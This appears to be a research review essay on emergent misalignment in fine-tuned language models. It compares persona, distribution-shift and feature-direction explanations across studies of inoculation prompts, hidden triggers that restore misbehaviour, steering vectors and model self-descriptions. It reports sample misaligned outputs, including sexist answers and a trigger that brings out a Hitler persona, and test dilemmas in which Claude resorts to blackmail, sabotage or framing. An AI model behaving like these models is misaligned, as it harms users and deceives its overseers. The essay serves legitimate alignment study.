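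Inoculation can also succeed in a simpler way. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model can learn to misbehave only after that sentence. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalisation. They report in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even arbitrary fixed prompts can keep a trait from spreading, although the size of the effect seems to depend strongly on the setup. The placebo results show that conditionalisation doesn't fully explain why inoculation works. But comparing an inoculated model with one trained without a prompt doesn't separate conditionalisation from the effect of changing the apparent intent.

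### The first step of training

All these experiments compare models after training, when many things have changed. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked at the first step of training, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the same insecure code under both the original and educational framings.

Nadaf took questions unrelated to code and paired a misaligned answer to each with an aligned one of similar length. The *margin* is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The training algorithm was Adam, which at the first step divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's own size. Only the sign is left, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount. If *u* is the list of these signs and ∇*M* is the direction in which the margin *M* rises fastest, the product ∇*M*·*u* measures how strongly the first step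 pushes the model towards misaligned answers.

The original framing pushed harder than the educational one in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it must come from the framing because the code was identical. But the difference was only about 7% as large as the push that both framings shared.

The first step aligned more closely with ∇*M* for other text than for insecure code. The cosine similarity was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for ordinary harmless chat, and 0.032 for the insecure-code data with the link between prompts and answers broken. Harmless chat is no evidence of malice, so most of what this measure detects must be something other than malice, and Nadaf does not establish what. The total weight changes in three models that had become misaligned also scored five to seven times lower than a single step on insecure code.

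The first step predicted how the margin would move over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 across prompts. However, the margin also rose on average after educational training, and the models' answers didn't follow the expected order. A judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on the original data, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. With 400 answers per model, a rate of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point, or more if answers to the same question are correlated, so the reversal may be due to chance. Either way, the large effect of intent in OpenAI's models did not appear here. Nadaf's result supports the direction of the effect that the persona explanation predicts, but not its size.

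### When the misbehaviour comes back

Dubiński and colleagues found that presenting insecure code as educational during training can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. They took the GPT-4.1 models trained on educational insecure code and put the standard questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. Misaligned answers rose from almost none to 7.1%. Asked about gender roles, for example, a model replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o trained on educational insecure code also stayed near zero, at 0.3%, so the effect doesn't appear in every model.

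Inoculated models behaved similarly. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI", although neither the original GPT-4.1 nor the secure-code models did. In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler without that prompt, but nearly always did with it. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led them to do so in a substantial share of answers. The results varied greatly between training runs, and models trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt had far fewer triggers.

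*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found much the same with an invented word that marked the training context. Prompts that negated the inoculation prompt often still produced misbehaviour, so the models seemed to respond more to the word than to the sentence's meaning.

The distribution-shift explanation fits these results most easily, since the misbehaviour returns when a prompt resembles the training prompts, even if its meaning is the opposite. Kwon and colleagues also studied inoculated models and found that similar activations bring misbehaviour back, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. They found the same pattern in models that had learned to write in capital letters, a habit with no obvious connection to motive, so the way inoculated behaviour returns need not have anything to do with malice.

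The educational models are harder for the persona explanation to account for. If the classroom request made insecure code innocent, training should not have linked a malicious character to classrooms. A supporter could say that the excuse was never fully convincing, because people with bad purposes also claim to have legitimate ones. That is plausible, but it needs a separate test. For example, researchers could have people rate the credibility of several excuses before training models on them. If the supporter is right, more credible excuses should produce less misalignment.

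Distance does not explain everything either. It can help predict where the misbehaviour returns, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code would express contempt for women when it misbehaves. A character who both writes insecure code and despises women would explain that. The feature-direction explanation can also fit the results if the triggers move activations along the misaligned direction, but so far this is an assumption.

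Another result from Dubiński and colleagues supports the view that stated motive affects what the model learns. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that described this as a kind of game. When the training data included written reasoning, which could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment in 3.1% of answers, compared with 6.3% when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning also made the training texts longer and different in form, so the motive it stated may not account for the whole difference.

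### Obedience and suspicion

Wyse and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation of emergent misalignment, in which the fine-tuned model follows instructions more readily and perceives hostile intent in harmless questions. It might then give a nasty answer because it infers that the user wants one, without having a malicious character of its own. This could also explain the result of the educational control, since examples in which users openly ask for insecure code would not teach the model that innocent requests hide harmful wishes.

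Obedience alone can't explain the triggers. Tan and colleagues found that the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" made educational models give some misaligned answers, though it asks for nothing harmful and had no such effect on the original model. "You write secure code" also made inoculated models misaligned again. Perceived hostility could help explain these results if such sentences make the model suspicious of the user. One could test this by asking the model what the user wants, with and without the trigger.

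Experiments without any training suggest a larger role for obedience. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same eight harmful answers into prompts in different ways. A Gemini model gave 30 to 32 percentage points more misaligned answers to other questions when the harmful answers appeared as examples of the assistant's replies than when they appeared as documents to consult. Labelling them as negative examples removed the effect. An instruction to continue in the same style and attitude raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68%, even when the harmful answers were in documents. The effect therefore depended on whether the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue. This fits the persona explanation, since a document gives little evidence about who the assistant is, but it also fits the simpler idea that the model treats copying the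 answers as its task. Several other models showed no difference between examples and documents.

### Does the training data need to be malicious?

Training a model on data with no harmful answers helps test how much emergent misalignment depends on malice. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on short statements of unpopular tastes, such as liking Soviet-era housing blocks. The model then gave misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9% of the time. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had notably less effect.

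The popular-taste control makes it hard to explain the results by distance alone. If the two datasets contain similar questions, their prompts should be about equally far from any test question, and only the answers differ. The distribution-shift explanation therefore has to include something about the answers.

The result also rules out a simple persona explanation in which only harmful acts suggest a harmful character. Tan and colleagues, who include Woodruff, propose that the model perceives malign intent even in these answers, because the "malicious, evil" prompt reduces misalignment from this dataset too. But conditionalisation could produce the same result, and their placebo comparison for emergent misalignment used only insecure code, not this dataset. Woodruff's other evidence is more direct. Models that had become misaligned through training on medical disinformation, lies or reward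 hacking also tended to prefer unpopular art and music. The two traits therefore seem to go together in the models, though this evidence doesn't show why.

Readers of Woodruff's post suggested ways to find that reason. One wanted to know whether the model had become evil or just contrary, and proposed asking it whether people should follow their passion when choosing a career. Claude had called this popular advice overrated and potentially harmful, so a contrary model should agree with Claude, while an evil one should recommend the advice. Another reader suggested keeping the unpopular tastes but having the assistant admit to them sheepishly, or setting the conversation in a doom metal forum, where loving funeral doom is normal and praising Taylor Swift is a provocation. If the model is picking up a wish to provoke, training on praise for Taylor Swift in that setting should cause more misalignment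 than training on praise for funeral doom.

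## Is one internal direction behind the misbehaviour, and was it there before training?

Distance and stated motive are properties of the training data, while the feature-direction explanation is about what happens inside the model. Without extra assumptions, it predicts only that removing a direction chosen in advance will bring misbehaviour down to about the starting model's level. Several groups have tried this or something close to it. Many of them call the direction a "persona", but passing this test isn't enough to support the persona explanation, because a direction that represented only harmful answers could pass it too. The direction would have to do more, such as respond to who is speaking as well as to the content, or bring out other traits that the same kind of person would have.

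### The "toxic persona" and other features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment on GPT-4o that used an OpenAI sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. The researchers steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was a feature for quotations from morally questionable characters, which they named "toxic persona". Its activity rose more in every misaligned model in the main comparison than in any aligned one. Because there were so many features to choose from, this perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems. The steering results are better evidence because they show that the feature can cause misalignment.

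Two findings support the feature's name. Some jailbreaks give the model a character to play, and others use different tricks. In pairs with one prompt of each kind, the feature is more active on the character prompt 93% of the time. Both kinds are meant to get forbidden answers out of the model, so the feature seems to respond to more than harmfulness. The steered model also answers in the style of a comically evil character.

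Another test is relevant to the persona explanation's claim that training favours characters who would have given the training answers. The researchers steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measured its loss on each training set. The loss fell for every set of incorrect advice and rose for almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature therefore helps the model fit the incorrect advice, as it should if the persona explanation is right, but strengthening a feature that only represented wrong answers would help too.

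The other nine features make a single direction less plausible. Six relate at least loosely to sarcasm, and three to fiction or first-person narrative. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to raise the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice raised one for understatement. Steering towards the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering towards one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No single feature, when used for steering, produced the same mixture of bad behaviours as any fine-tuned model. These results are compatible with the persona explanation, which allows for several characters, including a sarcastic adviser, but not with a feature-direction explanation that has only one direction.

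In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. Steering with one feature of Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Steering with features picked at random from those that shifted most during fine-tuning produced an average of 0.2% misaligned answers or less, even at their best settings, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by their descriptions. But only a fifth of the chosen features worked at all, and the size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it steered. In Gemma 2, three features each produced a different kind of misalignment, from megalomania to rigid rules about gender.

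Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the effective features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The persona explanation fits this result well, because a villainous answer in the Assistant's place is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain. However, the distribution-shift explanation could also account for it, because the questions and answers are much closer in form to the test questions than the documents are.

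### Directions for the Assistant and for single traits

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features, and OpenAI found that restoring them realigns the model. Suppressing many of these features in the original model did little to misalign it, so OpenAI describes them as protective, in contrast to the toxic persona feature, which drives misbehaviour. The feature that best restores alignment is called the "assistant persona", but the evidence for this name is weaker than for the toxic persona's. In web documents the feature responds most to instructions and explanations, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Seven of the ten best restoring features, including this one, concern answering questions, explaining things or giving advice, and all seven could be described as tracking a kind of text rather than a character. But the "assistant persona"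 feature is more active when the model answers a question as the assistant than when it answers the same question as the user, so it may partly track the speaker.

Anthropic's research on what it calls the Assistant Axis gives clearer evidence that models represent characters. The researchers prompted three open models to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The direction along which the characters differed most ran from consultants and analysts at one end to ghosts and hermits at the other, with the Assistant near the consultants. When steered away from the Assistant's end, some models invented human names, life stories and years of professional experience. These details have nothing to do with harm, but they fit together as parts of a character, so at least one direction can reasonably be called a "persona" direction.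 It isn't a direction for malice, though, because only some of the characters far from the Assistant complied with harmful requests, while those near it rarely did.

Each of Chen and colleagues' persona vectors represents a single trait, such as evil or dishonesty. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along such a vector and how much of the trait it then shows. Chen and colleagues also proposed using the vectors to screen training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this with false statements about recent events. For each statement, they generated one set of answers under an instruction to assert it and never admit that it was false, and another under an instruction describing a world in which it was true. They left both instructions out of the training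 data.

The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. On the persona vectors, both sets measured as more dishonest and manipulative than true answers, but to about the same degree, so the vectors separated false answers from true ones but didn't predict which set would cause more misalignment. How strongly the fine-tuned model still represented the true fact predicted misalignment better. Apart from one outlier, the models that still represented the truth while asserting the opposite were the most misaligned.

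We would expect this if the persona explanation were right, because someone who says what they know to be false is lying, while someone who believes it is only mistaken. The behaviour therefore fits the persona explanation even though the persona vectors don't distinguish the two cases. So a good or bad result for persona vectors doesn't necessarily count for or against the persona explanation.

### Do different models share the direction?

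If one direction causes emergent misalignment, models that became misaligned through different training data should share it. Soligo and colleagues found that they did. Li and colleagues report that the cosine similarities between such models' directions were mostly above 0.8, compared with almost 0 for random directions. According to *Persona Features*, removing a direction taken from one model also improved the behaviour of many other misaligned models. This is stronger evidence than results from steering one model, because a direction that changes behaviour in other models can't be an accident of the model it came from.

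Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also looked for a shared mechanism. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then measured which attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, pushed activations in the misaligned direction. Three of the 368 candidate heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Doing the same with random heads had much less effect. But the test used only nine questions, and all three training sets consisted of advice.

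Li and colleagues compared directions from a wider range of data:

| Starting model | Training data of the two models compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and bad financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Bad financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
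| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Training a model on harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, produces nearly the same direction as training it on dangerous medical advice. Rewriting the medical advice as code changes the direction much more. The format of the data therefore seems to affect the direction more than the harmfulness of the content does, which makes it harder to interpret the shared direction as a malicious character.

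Li and colleagues also tried transferring a direction between models. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The rise is strange because the two directions are almost perpendicular (cosine about −0.04), so removing one takes away less than 0.2% of the other's squared length. If the code direction were merely irrelevant to the medical model, removing it should have changed little. It may have carried something that suppressed misaligned answers, or removing it may have damaged the model more generally. Removing a random direction would be a useful comparison.

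The way researchers compute these directions also limits what the cosines can show. They subtract the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones, so the result includes any other difference between the two groups of answers. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their own directions may include content or style. Models trained on code often reply in code, which could make their directions less similar to those of advice models. A shared advice-giving tone could make the advice models' directions look more alike than they are. Li and colleagues' results rule out a direction that works for every misaligned model, but they leave open whether the models' directions share a smaller component.

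The training method can also affect whether a model moves towards a misaligned direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned and its activations moved towards a misaligned direction. With ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, only 0.3% were misaligned and the activations moved slightly the other way. Even in the LoRA run that followed the direction most closely, the cosine between the direction and the overall change was 0.17, so the direction accounted for about 3% of the change's squared length. Saying that training moved the activations along a direction therefore describes very little of what training did, though a small part of a change can have large effects.

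To test the eroded-safety idea from the forum, we can use a second direction that Drake and Eberstadt measured, from the chat model back to its pre-trained version. Every fine-tuned chat model moved back along it by a similar amount, including the well-behaved ones trained on secure code. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved the model towards misalignment. If this second direction is a fair measure of erosion, erosion isn't enough to produce the misbehaviour.

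### Was the direction there before fine-tuning?

If the persona explanation is right, the malicious character comes from pre-training, so its direction should exist before anyone fine-tunes the model on bad data. There is good evidence that such directions do. Anthropic found that the Assistant Axis looked very similar in the pre-trained versions of some of its models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pre-training, and that vectors from very early on can still steer the finished model. Drake and Eberstadt could also read their direction in a pre-trained Qwen model, though they note that its training text may already have included output from well-behaved chatbots.

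None of this favours the persona explanation much, because any model that predicts human writing has to represent harm, deceit and sarcasm somehow, and supporters of all three explanations can agree on that. The important question is whether fine-tuning uses the existing direction. Nadaf tested this by choosing a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saving it before examining any misaligned model.

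To find the directions, Nadaf ran the model twice on the same answer. The prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless in one run and carefully cautious in the other. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations over its words came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and found four main directions in each. Each set of directions spans a *subspace*, which contains every point that can be reached by combining them. The subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random ones would overlap by 0.0008. The subspace for code overlapped with the others too, although Li and colleagues had found very different directions in models trained on code and models trained on advice. Models may therefore represent a reckless speaker in much the same way across subjects, even if training on each subject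 changes them differently.

The word "persona" fits this subspace better than most, because the content stayed the same while the speaker changed. The subspace also lay mostly outside a similar one that Nadaf built for writing style. But recklessness is only one of the many traits that make up a character.

Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, with none in any of 83 groups of prompts. Removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the original subspace to the untouched model produced misaligned answers at rates that rose with steering strength, up to 45.4%, while adding a random vector produced none. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the feature-direction explanation without extra assumptions, and the results during training supported it.

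But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, with its score for that behaviour falling from 0.90 to 0. The subspace may link narrow misbehaviour to broad misbehaviour, or removing it may just have kept the model from learning to give bad answers of any kind, leaving nothing to spread. Nadaf says the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent any character. The random subspace was also a fairly weak control, because a few random directions out of 5,120 probably carry far less of the model's activity than directions it uses heavily.

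Removal *after* training worked much less well. Taking the subspace out of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of the misalignment, so the prediction that misalignment would return to the starting model's level failed. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or this form of removal may be weaker. Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace, without touching the activations, had no effect. All of these results come from one model of one size. Because the subspace came from a chat model, Nadaf can't say whether pre-training or post-training created it.

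Steering a model away from the misaligned direction during training can make it more misaligned. In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt did this while fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions had no such effect. They also describe a method by Chen and colleagues that steers *towards* a bad trait during training to prevent the model from acquiring it. Both results would make sense if training compensates for the steering, so that the model learns more of the trait when steering removes it and less when steering supplies it. Inoculation prompts may work in a similar way.

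### Inference or accumulation?

Nadaf contrasts two accounts of why the misbehaviour spreads. On the *inference* account, the model treats bad training data as evidence about who is writing and revises its idea of the author in every context. This is close to the persona explanation. On the *accumulation* account, training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes affect other behaviour as a by-product.

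The accounts predict different results when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects. Suppose all the bad answers are about medicine. Their author might be malicious, or might just know nothing about medicine. If the same number of bad answers cover medicine, finance, sport and code, ignorance of one subject no longer explains them, and a generally bad author becomes more likely. The inference account therefore predicts more misalignment from the mixed data. The accumulation account gives no reason to expect the mixture to have a larger effect than its parts.

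Nadaf measured how much training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on a mixture of bad data from four subjects raised it by 128.2 nats. Adding together the weight changes from four separate single-subject models raised it by 115.6 nats, and training on harmless data from the same four subjects raised it by 115.2. The bad mixture was about 13 nats ahead of both, as the inference account predicts. But harmless data produced about 90% of the rise, so most of it had nothing to do with a bad author. The 13-nat lead was also far smaller than the threshold Nadaf had set in advance for a meaningful difference. When Nadaf subtracted the change in the log-probability of *aligned* answers, the bad mixture fell 9.2 nats behind the combined single-subject models but stayed ahead of the harmless mixture.

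It is still unclear from the models' actual answers whether the misbehaviour depends on the number of subjects. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and the single-subject models 15.4% on average, a difference that could be chance. A model trained on a mixture of only code and finance did so 41.0% of the time. The misbehaviour clearly depends on bad data, because a model trained on the harmless mixture gave misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time.

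Even a clear result would not have singled out the persona explanation. Data on four subjects may lie closer to more of the test questions than data on one subject. If so, the distribution-shift explanation also predicts wider misbehaviour. Researchers could check this by measuring the distances between the training data and the test questions in the model before training.

### Spread without a character

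Gouki Minegishi and colleagues explain the spread through the geometry of features, without invoking an author or persona. A model represents far more features than its activations have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. The features therefore can't all be perpendicular to one another, just as no more than three directions can be mutually perpendicular in ordinary space. As a result, strengthening one feature also strengthens others that point in similar directions. If training pushes activations a distance *a* along a unit vector *v*, they also move *a*(*u*·*v*) along a neighbouring unit vector *u*. For example, if *v* is a feature for insecure code, *u* is a feature for harm, and the cosine between them is 0.3, a push of 10 along *v* moves the activations by 3 along *u*.

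As Vetter and colleagues summarise the account, data are most likely to cause emergent misalignment when their features lie close to toxic ones. Misalignment dropped when Minegishi and colleagues filtered out such data, which supports this claim.

Whether the superposition account competes with the persona explanation depends on why the features are close together. If features for insecure code and for contempt are close because the same people tend to write both, the overlap may be how the model stores its knowledge of characters. If some features are close only because the model lacked the room to separate them, the two accounts make different predictions. Researchers could test these with one pair of traits that often occur together in people but have features far apart, and another pair that rarely occur together but have features close together. The persona explanation predicts that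 training on one trait will bring out the other in the first pair, while the superposition account predicts this in the second.

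## Does the misaligned model act as one consistent character?

The persona explanation predicts which traits will spread together. Marks and colleagues argue that training on insecure code leads to a wish to harm humans because "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". This is the persona explanation's riskiest prediction. It covers any trait that people have, including ones that never appear in the training data, so many results could contradict it. The other two explanations are harder to contradict here, because neither distance from the training data nor a direction in the activations implies that a model's faults should fit together like those of a believable person.

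Asking a model to describe itself is a good test of whether it acts as one consistent character. The narrow datasets contain bad code or bad advice, but nothing about what kind of AI would give it. If training has made a malicious character more likely, that character should also appear in the model's answers about itself.

### What the models say about themselves

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six datasets, one of insecure code and five of bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, on subjects such as discrimination and dangerous advice, and a judge model scored the answers for harmfulness. They also showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly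 misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice never chose it, though they also gave harmful answers. Over ten tries at each question, the first three models gave at least one harmful answer to 87% to 93% of the questions, compared with 65% for the insecure code model, 97% for security and 92% for law. Weckauff and colleagues call the models that describe themselves as misaligned "coherent-persona" models and the others "inverted-persona" models.

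"Never" slightly overstates the contrast, because each trial counted only the majority choice over ten runs. A model that chose the misaligned system in 15% of runs would be recorded as choosing it in about one trial in 700. Training also changed the models' self-descriptions a little. When asked to rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, and the starting model scored 0.04.

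The inverted insecure-code model's description of itself may be accurate, since the model may be harmless most of the time. If every question is equally risky, a model that gives a harmful answer only 10% of the time will still give at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions when each is asked ten times. But this can't explain the inverted security and legal models, which were about as harmful as the coherent ones.

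Weckauff and colleagues also tested whether the models would recognise their own answers. They paired each real answer with an invented one of the opposite kind, so that a harmful answer always appeared next to a harmless one, and asked the model which it would be more likely to give. The finance model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time, but did no better than chance with its harmless ones. The insecure-code model picked 97% of its harmless answers and 14% of its harmful ones. The same split appeared, less sharply, in Llama 3.1 70B:

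| Training data (Llama 3.1 70B) | Chose the misaligned AI | Picked its own harmful answers | Picked its own harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Sports advice | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |

A model could produce this pattern without recognising anything, by choosing harmful or harmless answers more often in general. The test is therefore best seen as another measure of the model's self-assessment, and it gives the same result as the choice between two systems.

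### Can one character explain both groups?

A supporter of the persona explanation could argue that the inverted models are playing a liar, since someone who hides flaws in code may also hide their character. But bad medical advice is also deceptive, and models trained on it described themselves as misaligned. A careful liar would also have no reason to rate itself as more misaligned than the starting model rated itself.

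Fictional villains often announce what they are, and real people who do harm often think well of themselves, so human writing contains a character to fit either result. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. To get a prediction from it, someone would have to show in advance that the legal and security data suggest a more secretive author than the medical data do.

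The model might also switch characters. Marks and colleagues describe an imaginary model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who therefore answers such questions honestly. In the same way, a malicious character might answer the questions about discrimination while the old, well-behaved Assistant answers questions about the model. One could test this by asking for a self-description right after a harmful answer in the same conversation. If the malicious character is still speaking, the self-description should get worse.

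The three datasets that produced coherent models all came from one research group, and the other three came from another. So the split may reflect how people wrote the data, such as how long or blunt the answers are, more than it reflects character. Training a model on bad medical advice written in the same way as the legal and security data would help separate these possibilities. The results might also differ if questions about the model lie closer to some datasets than to others, which one could measure in the starting model.

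Self-descriptions are also a poor guide to behaviour in models that nobody has misaligned. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did. In a test of sycophancy, the correlation was 0.47 when both were measured in the same session and about zero when they were measured in separate sessions. Giving the models personas raised the separate-session correlation only to 0.09, because the personas changed what the models said about themselves without changing their behaviour to match. A mismatch between what a misaligned model says and does is therefore less surprising than it would be in a person, and is weaker evidence against the specific claim that the model has a malicious character. But such mismatches are still a problem for the broader idea that a model playing a character will both talk and act like that character.

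Two further results from Weckauff and colleagues suggest that self-description and behaviour can change separately. When they trained models to claim consciousness before training them on bad advice, the models rated themselves as more misaligned but gave harmful answers about as often as before. In the models' activations, the direction separating harmful from harmless answers was nearly perpendicular to the one separating bad self-ratings from good ones. But this was true in all six models, so it can't explain why only three were inverted.

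### A darker character, or trouble keeping characters apart?

Costa and Vicente ask whether the model can still play characters properly, which is a separate question from which character it plays. They distinguish two possibilities. In one, the Assistant shifts towards a darker character and the model's other characters stay intact. In the other, which they call "persona-model collapse", the model gets worse at telling characters apart and keeping each one stable.

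The moral questionnaire has 30 scored items, such as rating from 0 to 5 how strongly one agrees that all children need to learn respect for authority. Each model answered every item ten times in each of the 100 roles, for a total of 30,000 answers. GPT-4o chose extreme ratings far more often after training on insecure code, and training on secure code had a similar but weaker effect.

Costa and Vicente measured stability by how little a model's ten answers to the same item in the same role varied. Stability fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Answers that varied mostly did so by a single point after secure code, but often by two points or more after insecure code. GPT-4o's answers varied by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations of role and item after insecure code, in 2 after secure code and in none before training.

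The contrast was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale 30% of the time before training, 27% after training on secure code and 60% after training on insecure code. The models had not become less capable in general either, as none of the four scored clearly lower on a broad test of knowledge, and the insecure-code GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 attempts at looking up a number in a table.

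The researchers then looked inside one model, Qwen3-235B. They gave it 1,000 roles, recorded an activation for each, and calculated how many directions the differences between roles effectively used. If λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th main direction, this number is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. Four variances of 1 give 16/4, or 4. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7, because most of the differences now lie along one direction. Moving every role by the same amount towards a villain would leave the ratio unchanged, because it changes none of the variances. In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra fall was only half a percentage point,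 and there was one training run of each kind.

This result rules out a uniform shift as the full explanation, but an uneven shift could still produce it. Suppose training pushes some roles further towards the villain than others, and this raises one of the four equal variances from 1 to 2. The effective number of directions then falls by 11%, from 4 to 25/7 (about 3.6), without damage to the model's ability to represent characters. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that a shift in character can be more complex than a uniform one.

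To compare the misaligned models with villains, they also asked three of the original models to answer the moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. These characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. The insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated care and fairness highly and raised their ratings for most of the other values too. Their ratings don't look like those of any of the eight villains. A tendency to agree with everything would explain them more simply than a villain who lies about his values, though that is also possible.

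### Does a trained character carry over to new situations?

If training changes a character, a *good* character should also carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time. The researchers then tried two kinds of extra training. One used examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations much like the test. The other used examples of an AI advising a *user* who faced an ethical dilemma.

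| Extra training | Misaligned behaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with more of the AI's ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, rewritten to fit Anthropic's principles for Claude | About 1% |

Training on the rewritten advice matched the best result from training on similar dilemmas, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests, which training on similar dilemmas had not done reliably. Distance from the training data can explain why training on similar dilemmas had a narrow effect, but not why the more distant advice worked so well. The persona explanation can, because someone who thinks carefully about other people's dilemmas will probably behave well in their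 own.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned a habit of writing out ethical reasons, which guided what it did next. Most of the benefit came from rewriting the answers, and the comparison between the two kinds of data is confounded because the researchers improved the answers in different ways.

Other results from the same work suggest that the link between the model and the good character was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on documents about Claude's principles, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model still doesn't fully identify with the Claude persona.

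Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' work, he says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also co-authored the persona selection model, so he has no obvious reason to play down evidence for it. But his note sets out a team's research priorities and is not an experiment.

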